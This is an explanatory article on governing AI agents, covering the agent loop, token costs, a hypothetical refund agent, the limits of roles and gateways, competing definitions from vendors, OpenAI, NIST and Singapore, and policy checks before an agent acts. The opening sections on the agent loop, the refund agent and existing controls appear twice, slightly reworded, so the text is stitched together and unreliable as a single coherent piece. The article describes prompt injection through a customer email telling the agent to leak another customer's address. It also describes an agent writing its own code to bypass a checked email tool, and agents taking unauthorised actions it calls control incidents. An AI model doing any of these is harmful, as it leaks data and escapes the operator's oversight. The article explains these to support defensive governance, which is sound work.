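# AI agent governance: what it means and how policies, budgets, execution records, registries and testing work

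## How AI agents work and why existing controls do not fit them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It acts through other software, for example to search a database, make a payment or send an email. AI agent governance is the set of rules, technical controls and responsibilities by which an organisation decides what its agents may do, limits what they can spend, records what they did, keeps track of which agents it has, and tests them. Companies already have ways of controlling staff and software. Most of these still help, but they fit agents badly because of how agents work.

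Agents are still much less common than AI in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, while the share deploying agents was in single digits in nearly every business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports from a nationally representative survey that 18% of US firms used any kind of AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, so at most 18% used agents. The census figure for AI use is probably lower than Stanford's because it includes small firms. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50% to 60%. Both sources' data are about a year old, and adoption has probably grown since.

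### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. When someone asks it to do a job, it suggests a list of steps, and the user carries them out one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Tools let the model carry out these steps itself. A tool is outside software that the model can use, and a tool call is a request to that software, such as a database query or a payment.

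Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model only requests actions and never runs them. It writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a refund of $80 on order 5512. The developer's code then carries out the request and sends back the result, although Anthropic's servers do this for a few tools, such as web search. A company can therefore put a check between the request and the action, and many of the controls on agents are placed there.

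An agent repeats this exchange in a loop. The developer's program sends the model the task, standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call. The program runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then makes another tool call or gives a final answer, which ends the loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents a toolkit for building agents, gives a small example of fixing failing software tests. The model runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. That takes four rounds, and a bigger job can take dozens of tool calls. Unless the developer limits rounds or spending, the loop runs until the model finishes.

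Each round costs money because providers usually bill by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. Tool descriptions, tool calls and results all count towards the bill. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens. In late 2026, it lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The more capable Claude Fable 5.2 costs four times as much.

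Because the program resends the whole conversation with each request, the cost of a task grows faster than its number of steps. If the first request contains *a* tokens and each round adds *b* more, *n* requests use *na* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. If *a* is 3,000 and *b* is 500, five requests use 20,000 tokens, which cost 4 cents on Sonnet 5.5. Fifty requests use 762,500 tokens and cost about $1.53, or 38 times as much for ten times the steps. Caching reduces the cost considerably, since rereading text that the provider has recently stored costs 5% of the normal price on that model, but an agent stuck in a loop overnight is still expensive.

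The conversation is also the agent's working memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the conversation approaches that limit, Anthropic's toolkit replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns in its documentation that specific instructions from early on may be lost in the process. A rule typed at the start of a long task ("never refund gift cards") can therefore disappear partway through, so Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the program sends again with every request. Some agents also have long-term memory, which consists of notes or past conversations that the software stores and retrieves for later tasks.

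An agent can delegate part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. In Anthropic's toolkit, a subagent starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final answer, so the first agent's history doesn't show how the subagent reached that answer. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that, in the company's own testing, the model could coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

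Agents increasingly connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, and any agent that follows the standard can use them. In July 2026, the project's own blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems account for some of those downloads, so the figure is a better measure of developers' interest than of how many agents are in use.

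### A refund agent

Imagine a retailer that gives an agent the job of handling refund requests. On a simple case the agent takes four steps:

1. It reads the customer's email.
2. It looks up the customer's account and the order.
3. It issues the refund through the payment system.
4. It emails the customer to confirm.

An agent's execution path is the ordered series of steps it takes on one task. Nobody at the retailer wrote this one down in advance. If the customer mistypes the order number, the agent may search by surname and open three accounts before it finds the right one. If the customer complains about damage, it may pass the photographs to a subagent. Even the same email can lead to different paths, because one prompt may produce materially different actions on successive runs (*AI Identity*, 2026). In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) report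 seeing paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. They also point out that this variation is not a defect. An agent that could follow only one path would be ordinary software and would fail on the mistyped order number.

The first step is risky because the email comes from a stranger and reaches the model in the same conversation as the retailer's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the model follows them as if they came from its owner. A refund request might include an instruction to look up another customer and reply with that person's address.

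### Accounts, credentials, gateways and logs

The retailer already has four kinds of control that are relevant to the refund agent. Staff have accounts with roles, and each role is a set of permissions. A customer service clerk, for example, may view orders and issue refunds but not change prices. Programs have service credentials, which are passwords or keys that prove which program is calling. API gateways are servers that allow or block requests to internal systems, and logs record what happened.

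Much of the argument that these controls fall short comes from people who sell products to add on top of them. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) makes a widely applicable version of the argument, and both its authors work at the vendor Aurite AI. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* has three authors, two of whom work at the vendor Kyvvu. Neither paper measures how often the existing controls fail in practice. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey from East China Normal University, describes much the same difficulties, and most of the argument is easy to check against the example of the refund agent.

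A role, for example, works when a job needs roughly the same access every day. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that agents break this assumption because they discover what access they need while they are working. The retailer has to choose a role before it knows what steps the agent will take. If the agent can open only the account that matches the order number, it gets stuck when the number is mistyped. If it can search all accounts, it can do so in every case, including the one where the email contains an injected instruction. Security engineers usually aim for "least privilege", meaning each user gets only the permissions the task requires. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent can choose among several plans for the same task, each needing different permissions, so there may be no single minimum to grant.

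Suppose the retailer finds a sensible role anyway, one that lets the agent read accounts and send emails because its job requires both. The agent then reads one customer's account and emails the details to another. Each step was permitted, but the result is a data breach. Kaptein and colleagues use this as their central example and write that access control "prevents action categories; it cannot prevent action sequences". In their scheme, ordinary access control is the special case in which a rule ignores the agent's earlier actions.

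Retailers accept the risk that a clerk with the same two permissions could leak the same data, but they have never relied on roles alone to control clerks. A clerk handles only a few dozen cases a day, would probably find it odd if a customer's email contained instructions about somebody else's account, and can be fired for a leak. With an agent, the retailer needs other controls to replace training and the fear of dismissal.

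Service credentials work well for ordinary software because a developer can read the code and list every request the program will ever make. A retailer that knows which program is calling therefore knows roughly what the call will be. Agents are programs too, but Oswal and Cadeddu point out that the retailer can't make this inference about them, because the model picks the tool and composes the details on the spot. A valid credential shows that the refund agent is calling the payment system, but not whether this particular refund is a good idea.

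Credentials are also harder to manage for agents. People set up a service once and it runs for months, whereas an agent may exist for a single task. If the retailer starts a new copy of the refund agent for each email, hundreds may run in a day, each for only a few minutes, and some will start subagents that need their own access. No administrator can approve them one at a time. The retailer may be tempted to let the agent use an employee's login instead, but then the records will show the employee issuing the refunds.

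A typical gateway only allows or blocks a route, such as the connection from the agent to the payment system. The refund agent needs that route open, so the important checks are on how much money it sends and to whom, and those details are inside the message. For example, the July 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in a header, where a gateway can read it with little processing and refuse the call, but the arguments, such as the amount of a refund, stay in the body.

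I would not push this point as far as Oswal and Cadeddu do.

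## How AI agents work and why existing controls do not fit them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It acts through other software, for example to search a database, make a payment or send an email. AI agent governance is the rules, technical controls and responsibilities an organisation uses to decide what its agents may do, limit what they can spend, record what they did, keep track of which agents it has, and test them. Most of the controls companies already had for staff and software still help, but they fit agents badly because of how agents work.

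Far fewer organisations still use agents than use AI in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, while the share deploying agents was in single digits in nearly every business function. A US Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports on a nationally representative survey in which 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, so the share using agents was no higher than that. The census figure is probably so far below 88% because it includes small firms. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50% to 60%. Both sources describe adoption about a year ago, and it has probably grown since.

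### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model asked to do a job suggests a list of steps, which the user then carries out one by one. Tools let the model carry out those steps instead of the user. A tool is outside software that the model can use, and a tool call is a request to that software, such as a database query or a payment.

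Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model only writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a refund of $80 on order 5512. The developer's own code then carries out the request and sends back the result, although Anthropic's servers do this for a few tools, such as web search. A company can therefore check a request before it is carried out, and many of the controls on agents work at this point.

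An agent works in a loop. The developer's program sends the model the task, standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call. The program runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The model then makes another tool call or gives a final answer, which ends the loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents a toolkit for building agents, gives an example in which the task is to fix failing software tests. The model runs the tests, reads two files, edits the code, runs the tests again and reports success. That takes four rounds, and a bigger job can take dozens of tool calls. Unless the developer limits rounds or spending, the toolkit lets the loop run until the model finishes.

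Each round costs money because providers usually bill by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. Tool descriptions, tool calls and results all count towards the bill. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The same page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The more capable Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

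Because the program sends the whole conversation back with every request, the cost of a task grows faster than its number of steps. If the first request contains *a* tokens and each round adds *b* more, then *n* requests add up to *na* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. If *a* is 3,000 and *b* is 500, five requests use 20,000 tokens, which cost 4 cents on Sonnet 5.5. Fifty requests use 762,500 tokens and cost about $1.53, which is 38 times the cost for ten times the steps. Caching reduces the cost considerably, since re-reading text the provider has recently stored costs 5% of the normal price on that model.

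The conversation is also the agent's working memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When the conversation nears this limit, Anthropic's toolkit replaces the older part with a summary, which Anthropic warns may leave out specific instructions from early on. A rule typed at the start of a long task, such as "never refund gift cards", can therefore be lost partway through. The company advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the program sends again with every request. Some agents also have long-term memory, meaning notes or past conversations that the software stores and retrieves for later tasks.

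An agent can also delegate part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. In Anthropic's toolkit, the subagent starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final answer, so the first agent's history does not show how the subagent reached that answer. Anthropic reports that in its own testing, Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, and any agent that follows the standard can use them. In July 2026 the project's blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems presumably account for many of those downloads, so the number is a poor measure of how many agents are in use.

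### A refund agent

Imagine a retailer that gives an agent the job of handling refund requests. On a simple case the agent takes four steps:

1. It reads the customer's email.
2. It looks up the customer's account and the order.
3. It issues the refund through the payment system.
4. It emails the customer to confirm.

An agent's execution path is the ordered series of steps it takes on one task, and nobody at the retailer fixed this one in advance. If the customer mistypes the order number, the agent may search by surname and open three accounts before it finds the right one. If the customer complains about damage, it may pass the photographs to a subagent. Even the same email can lead to different paths on different days. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that one prompt may produce materially different actions on successive runs. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), Kaptein, Khan and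 Podstavnychy report seeing paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands. They regard this variation as what makes agents useful, rather than as a defect. Software that could follow only the four steps above would fail on the mistyped order number.

The first step is itself risky because the email comes from a stranger and reaches the model in the same conversation as the retailer's instructions. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its owner. A refund request might include a line telling the agent to look up another customer and reply with that person's address.

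### Accounts, credentials, gateways and logs

The retailer already has several controls that are relevant to the refund agent. Staff accounts have roles, which are sets of permissions. A customer service clerk, for example, may view orders and issue refunds but not change prices. Programs have service credentials, which are passwords or keys that prove which program is calling. API gateways are servers that accept or reject requests to internal systems. Logs record what happened.

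Much of the case that these controls fall short comes from people who sell products to add to them. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), who both work at the vendor Aurite AI, go through the old controls one by one in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* has three authors, two of them at the vendor Kyvvu. Neither paper measures how often the old controls fail in practice. But Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe many of the same difficulties in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from East China Normal University. Most of the argument is also easy to check against the refund agent.

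Roles work when a job needs roughly the same access every day. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that agents break this assumption because they discover what access they need while they are working. The retailer has to choose a role before it knows what steps the agent will take. If the agent can open only the account that matches the order number, it cannot handle the case where the number is mistyped. If it can search all accounts, it has that power on every case, including the one where the email contains an injected instruction. Security engineers usually aim for "least privilege", meaning each user gets only the permissions the task requires. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent can choose among several plans for the same task, each needing different permissions, so there may be no single minimum to grant.

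Suppose the retailer finds a sensible role anyway, one that lets the agent read accounts and send emails because its job requires both. The agent then reads one customer's account and emails the details to another customer. Both steps were permitted, but together they cause a data breach. Kaptein and colleagues, who focus on sequences like this, write that access control "prevents action categories; it cannot prevent action sequences". In their scheme, ordinary access control is a special case in which the rule ignores everything the agent did earlier.

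Retailers accept that a clerk with the same two permissions could leak the same data, because roles are not the only control on clerks. A clerk handles a few dozen cases a day, would probably find it odd if a customer's email contained instructions about somebody else's account, and can be fired for a leak. With an agent, the retailer has to find other controls to replace staff training and the fear of dismissal.

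Service credentials work well for ordinary software because a developer can read the code and list the requests the program can make. Once the retailer knows which program is calling, it also knows roughly what the call will be. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that this inference fails for agents, even though they are also programs, because the model picks the tool and composes the details on the spot. A valid credential shows that the refund agent is calling the payment system, but not whether this particular refund is a good idea.

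Credentials are also harder to manage for agents, because people set up a service once and it runs for months, whereas an agent may exist for a single task. If the retailer starts a new copy of the refund agent for each email, hundreds may run in a day, each for only a few minutes, and some will start subagents that need their own access. No administrator can approve them one at a time. If the retailer avoids those approvals by letting the agent use an employee's login, every later record will show the employee issuing the refunds.

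A typical gateway allows or blocks a route, such as the connection from the agent to the payment system, but the refund agent needs that route open. The gateway would have to check how much money goes to whom, and those details are inside the message. For example, the July 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in a header, where a gateway can read it with little processing and refuse the call, but the arguments, such as the amount of a refund, stay in the body.

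Oswal and Cadeddu overstate this a little. A gateway can be built to read message bodies, and the refund tool is ordinary code, so the retailer can make it reject any refund larger than the order. The harder cases depend on earlier calls. Suppose the payment system is slow to respond and the agent, with no confirmation that the refund went through, tries again. Both requests are for the right amount and the right customer, and the retailer pays twice unless the tool keeps track of earlier refunds. Zhou and Zhang count such retries among the problems that a check on a single call can't resolve.

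An agent that can write and run its own code may also write a function that sends email directly, bypassing the tool that the company checks. Kaptein and colleagues add that most agents now deployed in companies can't run code without restriction. The refund agent can't either.

The retailer's logs will show that $80 left the payment system at 10:42 and that an email went out a minute later. They are unlikely to show that a sentence in the customer's message led to both, because that sentence is in the agent's conversation and the payment and email systems record only their own events. Oswal and Cadeddu also object that the company whose agent is in question writes, stores and displays the log. Such a log is fine for finding bugs but is weak evidence in a dispute with a customer who insists that the money never came.

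All of this assumes the retailer knows the refund agent exists. Staff normally join through a hiring process and services through an IT department, but anyone who can call a model over the internet can start an agent. Oswal and Cadeddu conclude that a company has to search for its agents instead of relying on a list. Someone in marketing with a database login and access to a model could build the same loop in an afternoon, and the database would record the agent's queries as that person's.

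## What "AI agent governance" means: the competing definitions

Companies, policy researchers and governments use the phrase "AI agent governance" for different things. A company usually means the controls it puts on its own agents, such as a cap on the refunds they can issue. Policy researchers more often ask who is responsible for the harm an agent does, and what shared rules and institutions would help. Governments have begun to publish guidance that draws on both.

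There is also no consensus on what an agent is, as *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) both note. The first is from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, and the second is from IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

### Controls that a company runs

Kaptein and colleagues define governing an agent as balancing how often it completes its tasks against the harm from its violations, such as legal trouble, data breaches and lost reputation. Their formula maximizes the useful work a company gets from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations under a set limit. By this definition, a retailer that blocked every refund would be governing its agent badly, even though it would never make an improper refund.

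They don't count every safeguard as governance. Standing instructions such as "never email one customer's details to another" make a leak less likely, but they can't block the email if the agent tries to send it. Checks that developers build into the agent's own code are self-regulation, because the company can't audit or update them separately from the agent. Governance may call for human approval, but approval alone isn't governance. A manager with hundreds of refunds to approve will soon stop reading them, and the agent may have opened the wrong accounts before it asked. A separate program that checks each action doesn't count either if the agent can skip the check.

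That is narrower than common usage. IMDA, for instance, lists guardrails and human approvals among an agent's controls. Kaptein and colleagues still want companies to keep all of these methods, so the disagreement is partly about a word. But they have a practical point about approval, because somebody must decide which refunds go to a manager and what the manager sees before agreeing, and making those decisions is most of the work of controlling the agent.

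Oswal and Cadeddu instead define the task by authority, which is what the company allows an agent to do, such as which accounts it can open and how much it can pay out. They argue that a company has to limit that authority while the agent is running, because inspecting the code beforehand can't show what details the model will put into a payment. They are more tolerant of checks inside the agent's own code, which they concede are enough if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with nobody outside the company and will never have to prove to an outsider what it did. The refund agent has only a few tools, but it doesn't meet the other two conditions because it deals with customers, who dispute refunds.

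Confusingly, they divide the subject into five parts and also use "governance" for just one of them, the decision whether to allow an action. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement*, Microsoft treats agent governance as one of nine domains of AI governance. In *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, Microsoft's IT department says it aims to keep internal agents "useful, safe, and properly scoped". This aim allows for usefulness, as does the definition from Kaptein and colleagues. Microsoft's architecture consists largely of products it sells.

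### Who answers for an agent

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, focuses more on blame. In its example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Each party can blame the others, because each could have done something to prevent the purchase. The company that developed the model could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

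The paper argues that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an AI agent causes. A company counts as a human entity, but an AI system alone does not. Society needs to agree on baseline practices for developers, deployers and users so that it can identify who fell short after an accident. The paper proposes seven: checking that the agent suits the task, restricting its actions and requiring approval for some, setting its default behaviour, making its activity legible to people, monitoring it automatically, making its actions attributable to someone, and keeping the ability to interrupt it.

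A retailer could run nearly all of these itself, so the list overlaps heavily with the controls that vendors sell, but the purpose is different. If the refund agent pays $800 instead of $80, the retailer cares about its controls because they might have prevented the $720 overpayment. Shavit and colleagues also value them as evidence of whether the retailer or the model's developer was careless. The paper also covers effects that no single company's controls can address, including races to adopt agents, job losses and many agents failing in the same way at once.

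OpenAI develops models, so it has a stake in how much responsibility falls on deployers and users. The paper makes no strong recommendation on that split, and the question is still open three years later. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, announces the findings of a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people. The work still to do includes clarifying the responsibilities of "model developers, deployers, and users".

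The 2023 paper also treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree, rather than drawing a line between agents and other software. Agenticness rises with the difficulty of a system's goals, the complexity of its surroundings, its adaptability and its ability to work unsupervised. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) takes a similar approach, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025) cites this work among efforts to make agents' operation more visible.

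Other proposals look more like public infrastructure. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates", which an independent body would issue to developers to inform other developers and agents about how an agent behaves. A retailer buying a refund agent could check the certificate instead of relying on the seller's marketing. In early 2026, NIST set up an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote international standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

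### What governments have published

Singapore has the most complete official account of agent governance. Its digital minister launched a framework from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) at Davos in January 2026. The ministry, MDDI, describes it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA revised the text in May after more than 60 companies commented.

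IMDA divides agent governance into four "dimensions". A company should assess and bound the risks before it deploys an agent, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls and processes in place, and enable end users to act responsibly. Bounding the risks depends on distinguishing an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to act). The two can vary separately. For example, an agent that can only read customer accounts but plans its own searches has a smaller action-space and more autonomy than one that issues refunds by following a detailed script. The retailer can therefore make its agent safer by taking away a tool or by requiring approval for refunds above a certain amount.

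Like Kaptein and colleagues, IMDA worries that approval can become a formality. People tend to trust a capable system too readily, which IMDA calls automation bias. It suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. For example, a manager who approves 500 refunds in a row at four seconds each probably isn't checking them.

American agencies have mostly worked on parts of the subject. NIST's *New Concept Paper on Identity and Authority of Software Agents*, from early 2026, concentrates on how agents identify themselves and what permissions they get. It defines AI agents as "software systems that use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks", which is broad enough to include a spam filter. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, has a better definition. Under it, an agent can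 interact with an environment, receive information and act on its own towards a specified goal, and it typically combines a generative model with software that gives the model tools.

That later document calls these systems "SI agents", for "super intelligence". Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use the term in place of AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). OCC (2026), a framework for examiners issued by the regulator of America's national banks, defines SI as the technologies that people previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the refund agent counts as an SI agent.

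### Alignment, security and AI governance in general

Alignment concerns what a model tends to do, especially whether it tries to do what people want, while governance concerns what an organisation lets it do. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that even a perfectly aligned agent would need bounds on its authority, because alignment is a property of the model and authority depends on how a company deploys it.

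This argument is missing a step, because two things can be distinct without both needing limits. If "perfectly aligned" means the agent always knows what the retailer would want and does it, the agent never attempts a payment that a sensible bound would block, and the bound only adds delay.

The claim holds up much better for an agent that merely has good intentions. Such an agent can still issue a refund twice if the payment system fails to confirm the first one, or rely on a tool description that somebody has tampered with. Kaptein and colleagues describe a case where good intentions don't help. A financial firm keeps an information barrier between its advisers and its traders, and each side has an agent. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. This exchange can breach the barrier even though neither agent broke a rule by itself, and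 neither can see everything that happened.

It also matters whose wishes the agent follows. Shavit and colleagues define "user-alignment" as a system's tendency to pursue the goals its user specifies. A perfectly user-aligned agent would help a dishonest clerk refund his own purchases.

Oswal and Cadeddu have a commercial interest in their view because they sell software that bounds agents' authority. The OCC, a bank regulator with no such interest, similarly suggests that controls should become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Better alignment should still allow looser bounds, since blocking legitimate refunds also does harm.

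Security is about keeping attackers out. NIST (2026) has a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish attacks from what they call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. If the refund agent pays goodwill credits that the retailer forbids, that is a control incident. If it leaks an address because a customer's email contained hidden instructions, the agencies treat the leak as instructed by the attacker. The agent is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Governance has to deal with both. For example, a rule that the agent may email only the customer whose order it is handling would stop the leak whether or not an attacker caused it.

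General AI governance also covers matters that arise even when a model never acts, such as privacy and data quality. If the retailer's model scores customers for fraud risk and a clerk decides whether to give a refund, the fairness of the scores is a general question. It also becomes a question of agent governance once the agent itself refuses the refund. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes this as a shift from access control, which governs what data a system can reach, to "action control", which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. The boundary is not sharp. The OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk, since a bad payment is an operational problem for a bank regardless of who or what made it.

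### How the sources divide the field

Oswal and Cadeddu divide agent governance into five "primitives", or basic building blocks, each of which answers a question:

- Discovery: does the company know that this agent exists?
- Identity: can the agent prove what it is?
- Governance: may it take this action, with the decision made beforehand?
- Attestation: what happened, in a form that somebody else can check?
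- Supply chain: what is the agent made of, and has that changed?

Microsoft's definition of agent governance has four functions, which InfoQ lists as policy, control, visibility and proof. Policy sets requirements, control turns them into rules that apply while the agent runs, visibility captures what the agent does, and proof turns those observations into evidence for auditors. Darapaneni and colleagues give seven functions for a "governance control plane", their name for the part of a system that decides, enforces and records.

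The table compares these schemes and Singapore's with five kinds of control a company might run: policies (rules that software can check), budgets (limits on what an agent may consume), records of what agents did, registries (maintained lists of agents) and testing.

| Control | Five primitives | Microsoft's four functions | Singapore's four dimensions | Seven control-plane functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
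| Policies | Governance | Policy, control | Bounding risks, technical controls | Authority, enforcement |
| Budgets | No separate part | Token limits and quotas, under control | No separate part | Budget and breaker |
| Records | Attestation | Visibility, proof | Monitoring, under technical controls | Lineage, observability |
| Registries | Discovery, identity | No separate part | Identity management, under bounding risks | No separate part |
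| Testing | No separate part | Evaluations, a separate domain | Testing before and after release, under technical controls | Evaluation |
| Other matters | Supply chain | Data and model governance, separate domains | Human accountability, end-user responsibility | Adaptation |

All four have an obvious place for policies and records. The five primitives leave out spending, testing and people, so a retailer could build all five and still not have decided which manager is responsible for the refund agent. Microsoft's functions describe the stages a rule goes through, from document to audit, so they suit any control but name few specific ones. Visibility captures the behaviour of systems the company has already connected, which may not include an agent that someone in marketing built in an afternoon.

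Singapore's IMDA scheme is the strongest on people. Besides accountability, it covers staff training and the risk that employees lose the skills they would need if the agent stopped working. It has no separate heading for budgets, although a spending cap would fit easily under limits and permissions. Only Darapaneni and colleagues make budgets a main function, but they have no function for finding or listing agents. They present their terms as a working vocabulary, not an established taxonomy.

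### Whether all five primitives are necessary

Oswal and Cadeddu go further than the others by arguing that each of their five parts is necessary. They ask what must be true for a company to permit a single action and later prove what happened, then try to show that no part can replace another.

The company also needs a way to discover agents that don't identify themselves, because they escape its identity checks, policies and records. Knowing that agents exist doesn't prove which one is making a request, and proving an agent's identity doesn't restrict what it can do unless a rule is attached to that identity. A system's own account of its decisions is poor evidence in a dispute. If somebody replaced one of the refund agent's software components last night, the agent could still prove its identity, request only permitted refunds and leave an accurate record of them, so these controls may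 not reveal the change. The paper leaves open whether a sixth primitive exists.

To their credit, they kept supply chain on the list although their own control plane doesn't yet include it. But the result depends on the question they start from. A company needs attestation if it must convince outsiders but can do without it if it never has to, as they concede when they describe the cases where simpler checks are enough.

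The parts are also less separate than the argument implies. In their own system, one kind of discovery is a by-product of the policy check. When an agent attempts an action nobody has defined, the check refuses it, and the refusal alerts staff to the attempt. This doesn't reveal agents that never submit their actions to the check, and the tool for finding those isn't running yet. Supply chain also overlaps with policy. Kaptein and colleagues propose a rule that compares a digital fingerprint of the agent's current definition with the one the company registered, although a component outside that definition could still change unnoticed.

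Discovery would matter less if every important system refused callers without an agent identity. That is hard to enforce while people can let an agent use their own login.

The same test of necessity also supports some of the controls that Oswal and Cadeddu leave out. Suppose the refund agent gets stuck one night and reads the same account thousands of times. The retailer knows the agent, the agent has proved its identity, every read is permitted, the record is complete and no component has changed, but the bill still grows until morning. A policy that kept a running total could stop this, so budgets might count as part of Oswal and Cadeddu's "governance" primitive.

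Testing is harder to fit in. An agent that accepts feeble excuses and regularly pays $40 to people who aren't entitled to it can pass all five checks. The retailer will notice only if somebody tries the agent on sample cases or reviews its results. Oswal and Cadeddu could reply that this is a problem of quality. Kaptein and colleagues count successful tasks in their definition, so for them it is a problem of governance. Both omissions probably come from starting with a single action, since total spending and error rates appear only across many actions.

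## How policies are checked before an agent acts

An instruction such as "email only the customer whose order you are handling" becomes a policy when a separate program, called a policy engine, compares the address on each outgoing email with the address on the order. The engine's decisions take effect at an enforcement point that every action must pass through, often a gateway between the agent and its tools.

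### One check from start to finish

Suppose the refund agent has paid a refund and now wants to email the customer. The check has five steps:

1. The model requests the email tool and supplies an address and a message. The enforcement point holds the request.
2. The policy engine gathers context, such as which agent made the request, what it has done on this task and what data it has read.
3. The engine evaluates the policies that apply.
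4. It returns a decision, which may be to allow the email, block it, alter it or ask a person.
5. It records the request, the context, the decision and the version of the policies in force.

The engine rarely has to reread all of an agent's earlier steps, so gathering context need not be slow even after a thousand of them. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a few running values for each task, such as the number of steps, the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read and whether a person has approved anything. The engine updates these values after each step and can check most policies using them alone.

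Systems differ in what happens after a refusal. In the scheme from Kaptein and colleagues, a block ends the task and alerts someone. A milder outcome, which they call steering, pauses the agent and may add a hint to its conversation before it continues. In one mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sends the refusal and the reason back to the model and tells it to find a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software turns to a person, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Ending the task is safer if an attacker has hijacked the agent, because the agent could otherwise keep trying variations until one got through. But if the agent has only mistyped an address, ending the task needlessly leaves a customer without a reply.

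A policy check can prevent an action only if it happens first. Oswal and Cadeddu call a later decision "not a control but a report". A company can still check the logs against its policies afterwards. This won't unsend an email, but it may reveal a wrong refund in time to reverse it. Checking logs afterwards is also the only option when an outside agent service shares its logs but offers no way to intercept actions.

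Some policies don't depend on the task, such as a rule that every agent must have a named owner or a rule that agents may run only during office hours. The engine can check these once and refuse to start the task if any is violated.

### The policy function and the risk budget

Kaptein and colleagues give the most general account of what a policy can take into consideration. They define each policy as a function:

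π(A, P, s∗, Σ) → [0, 1]

The four inputs are:

- A, the agent, along with what the company has registered about it, such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
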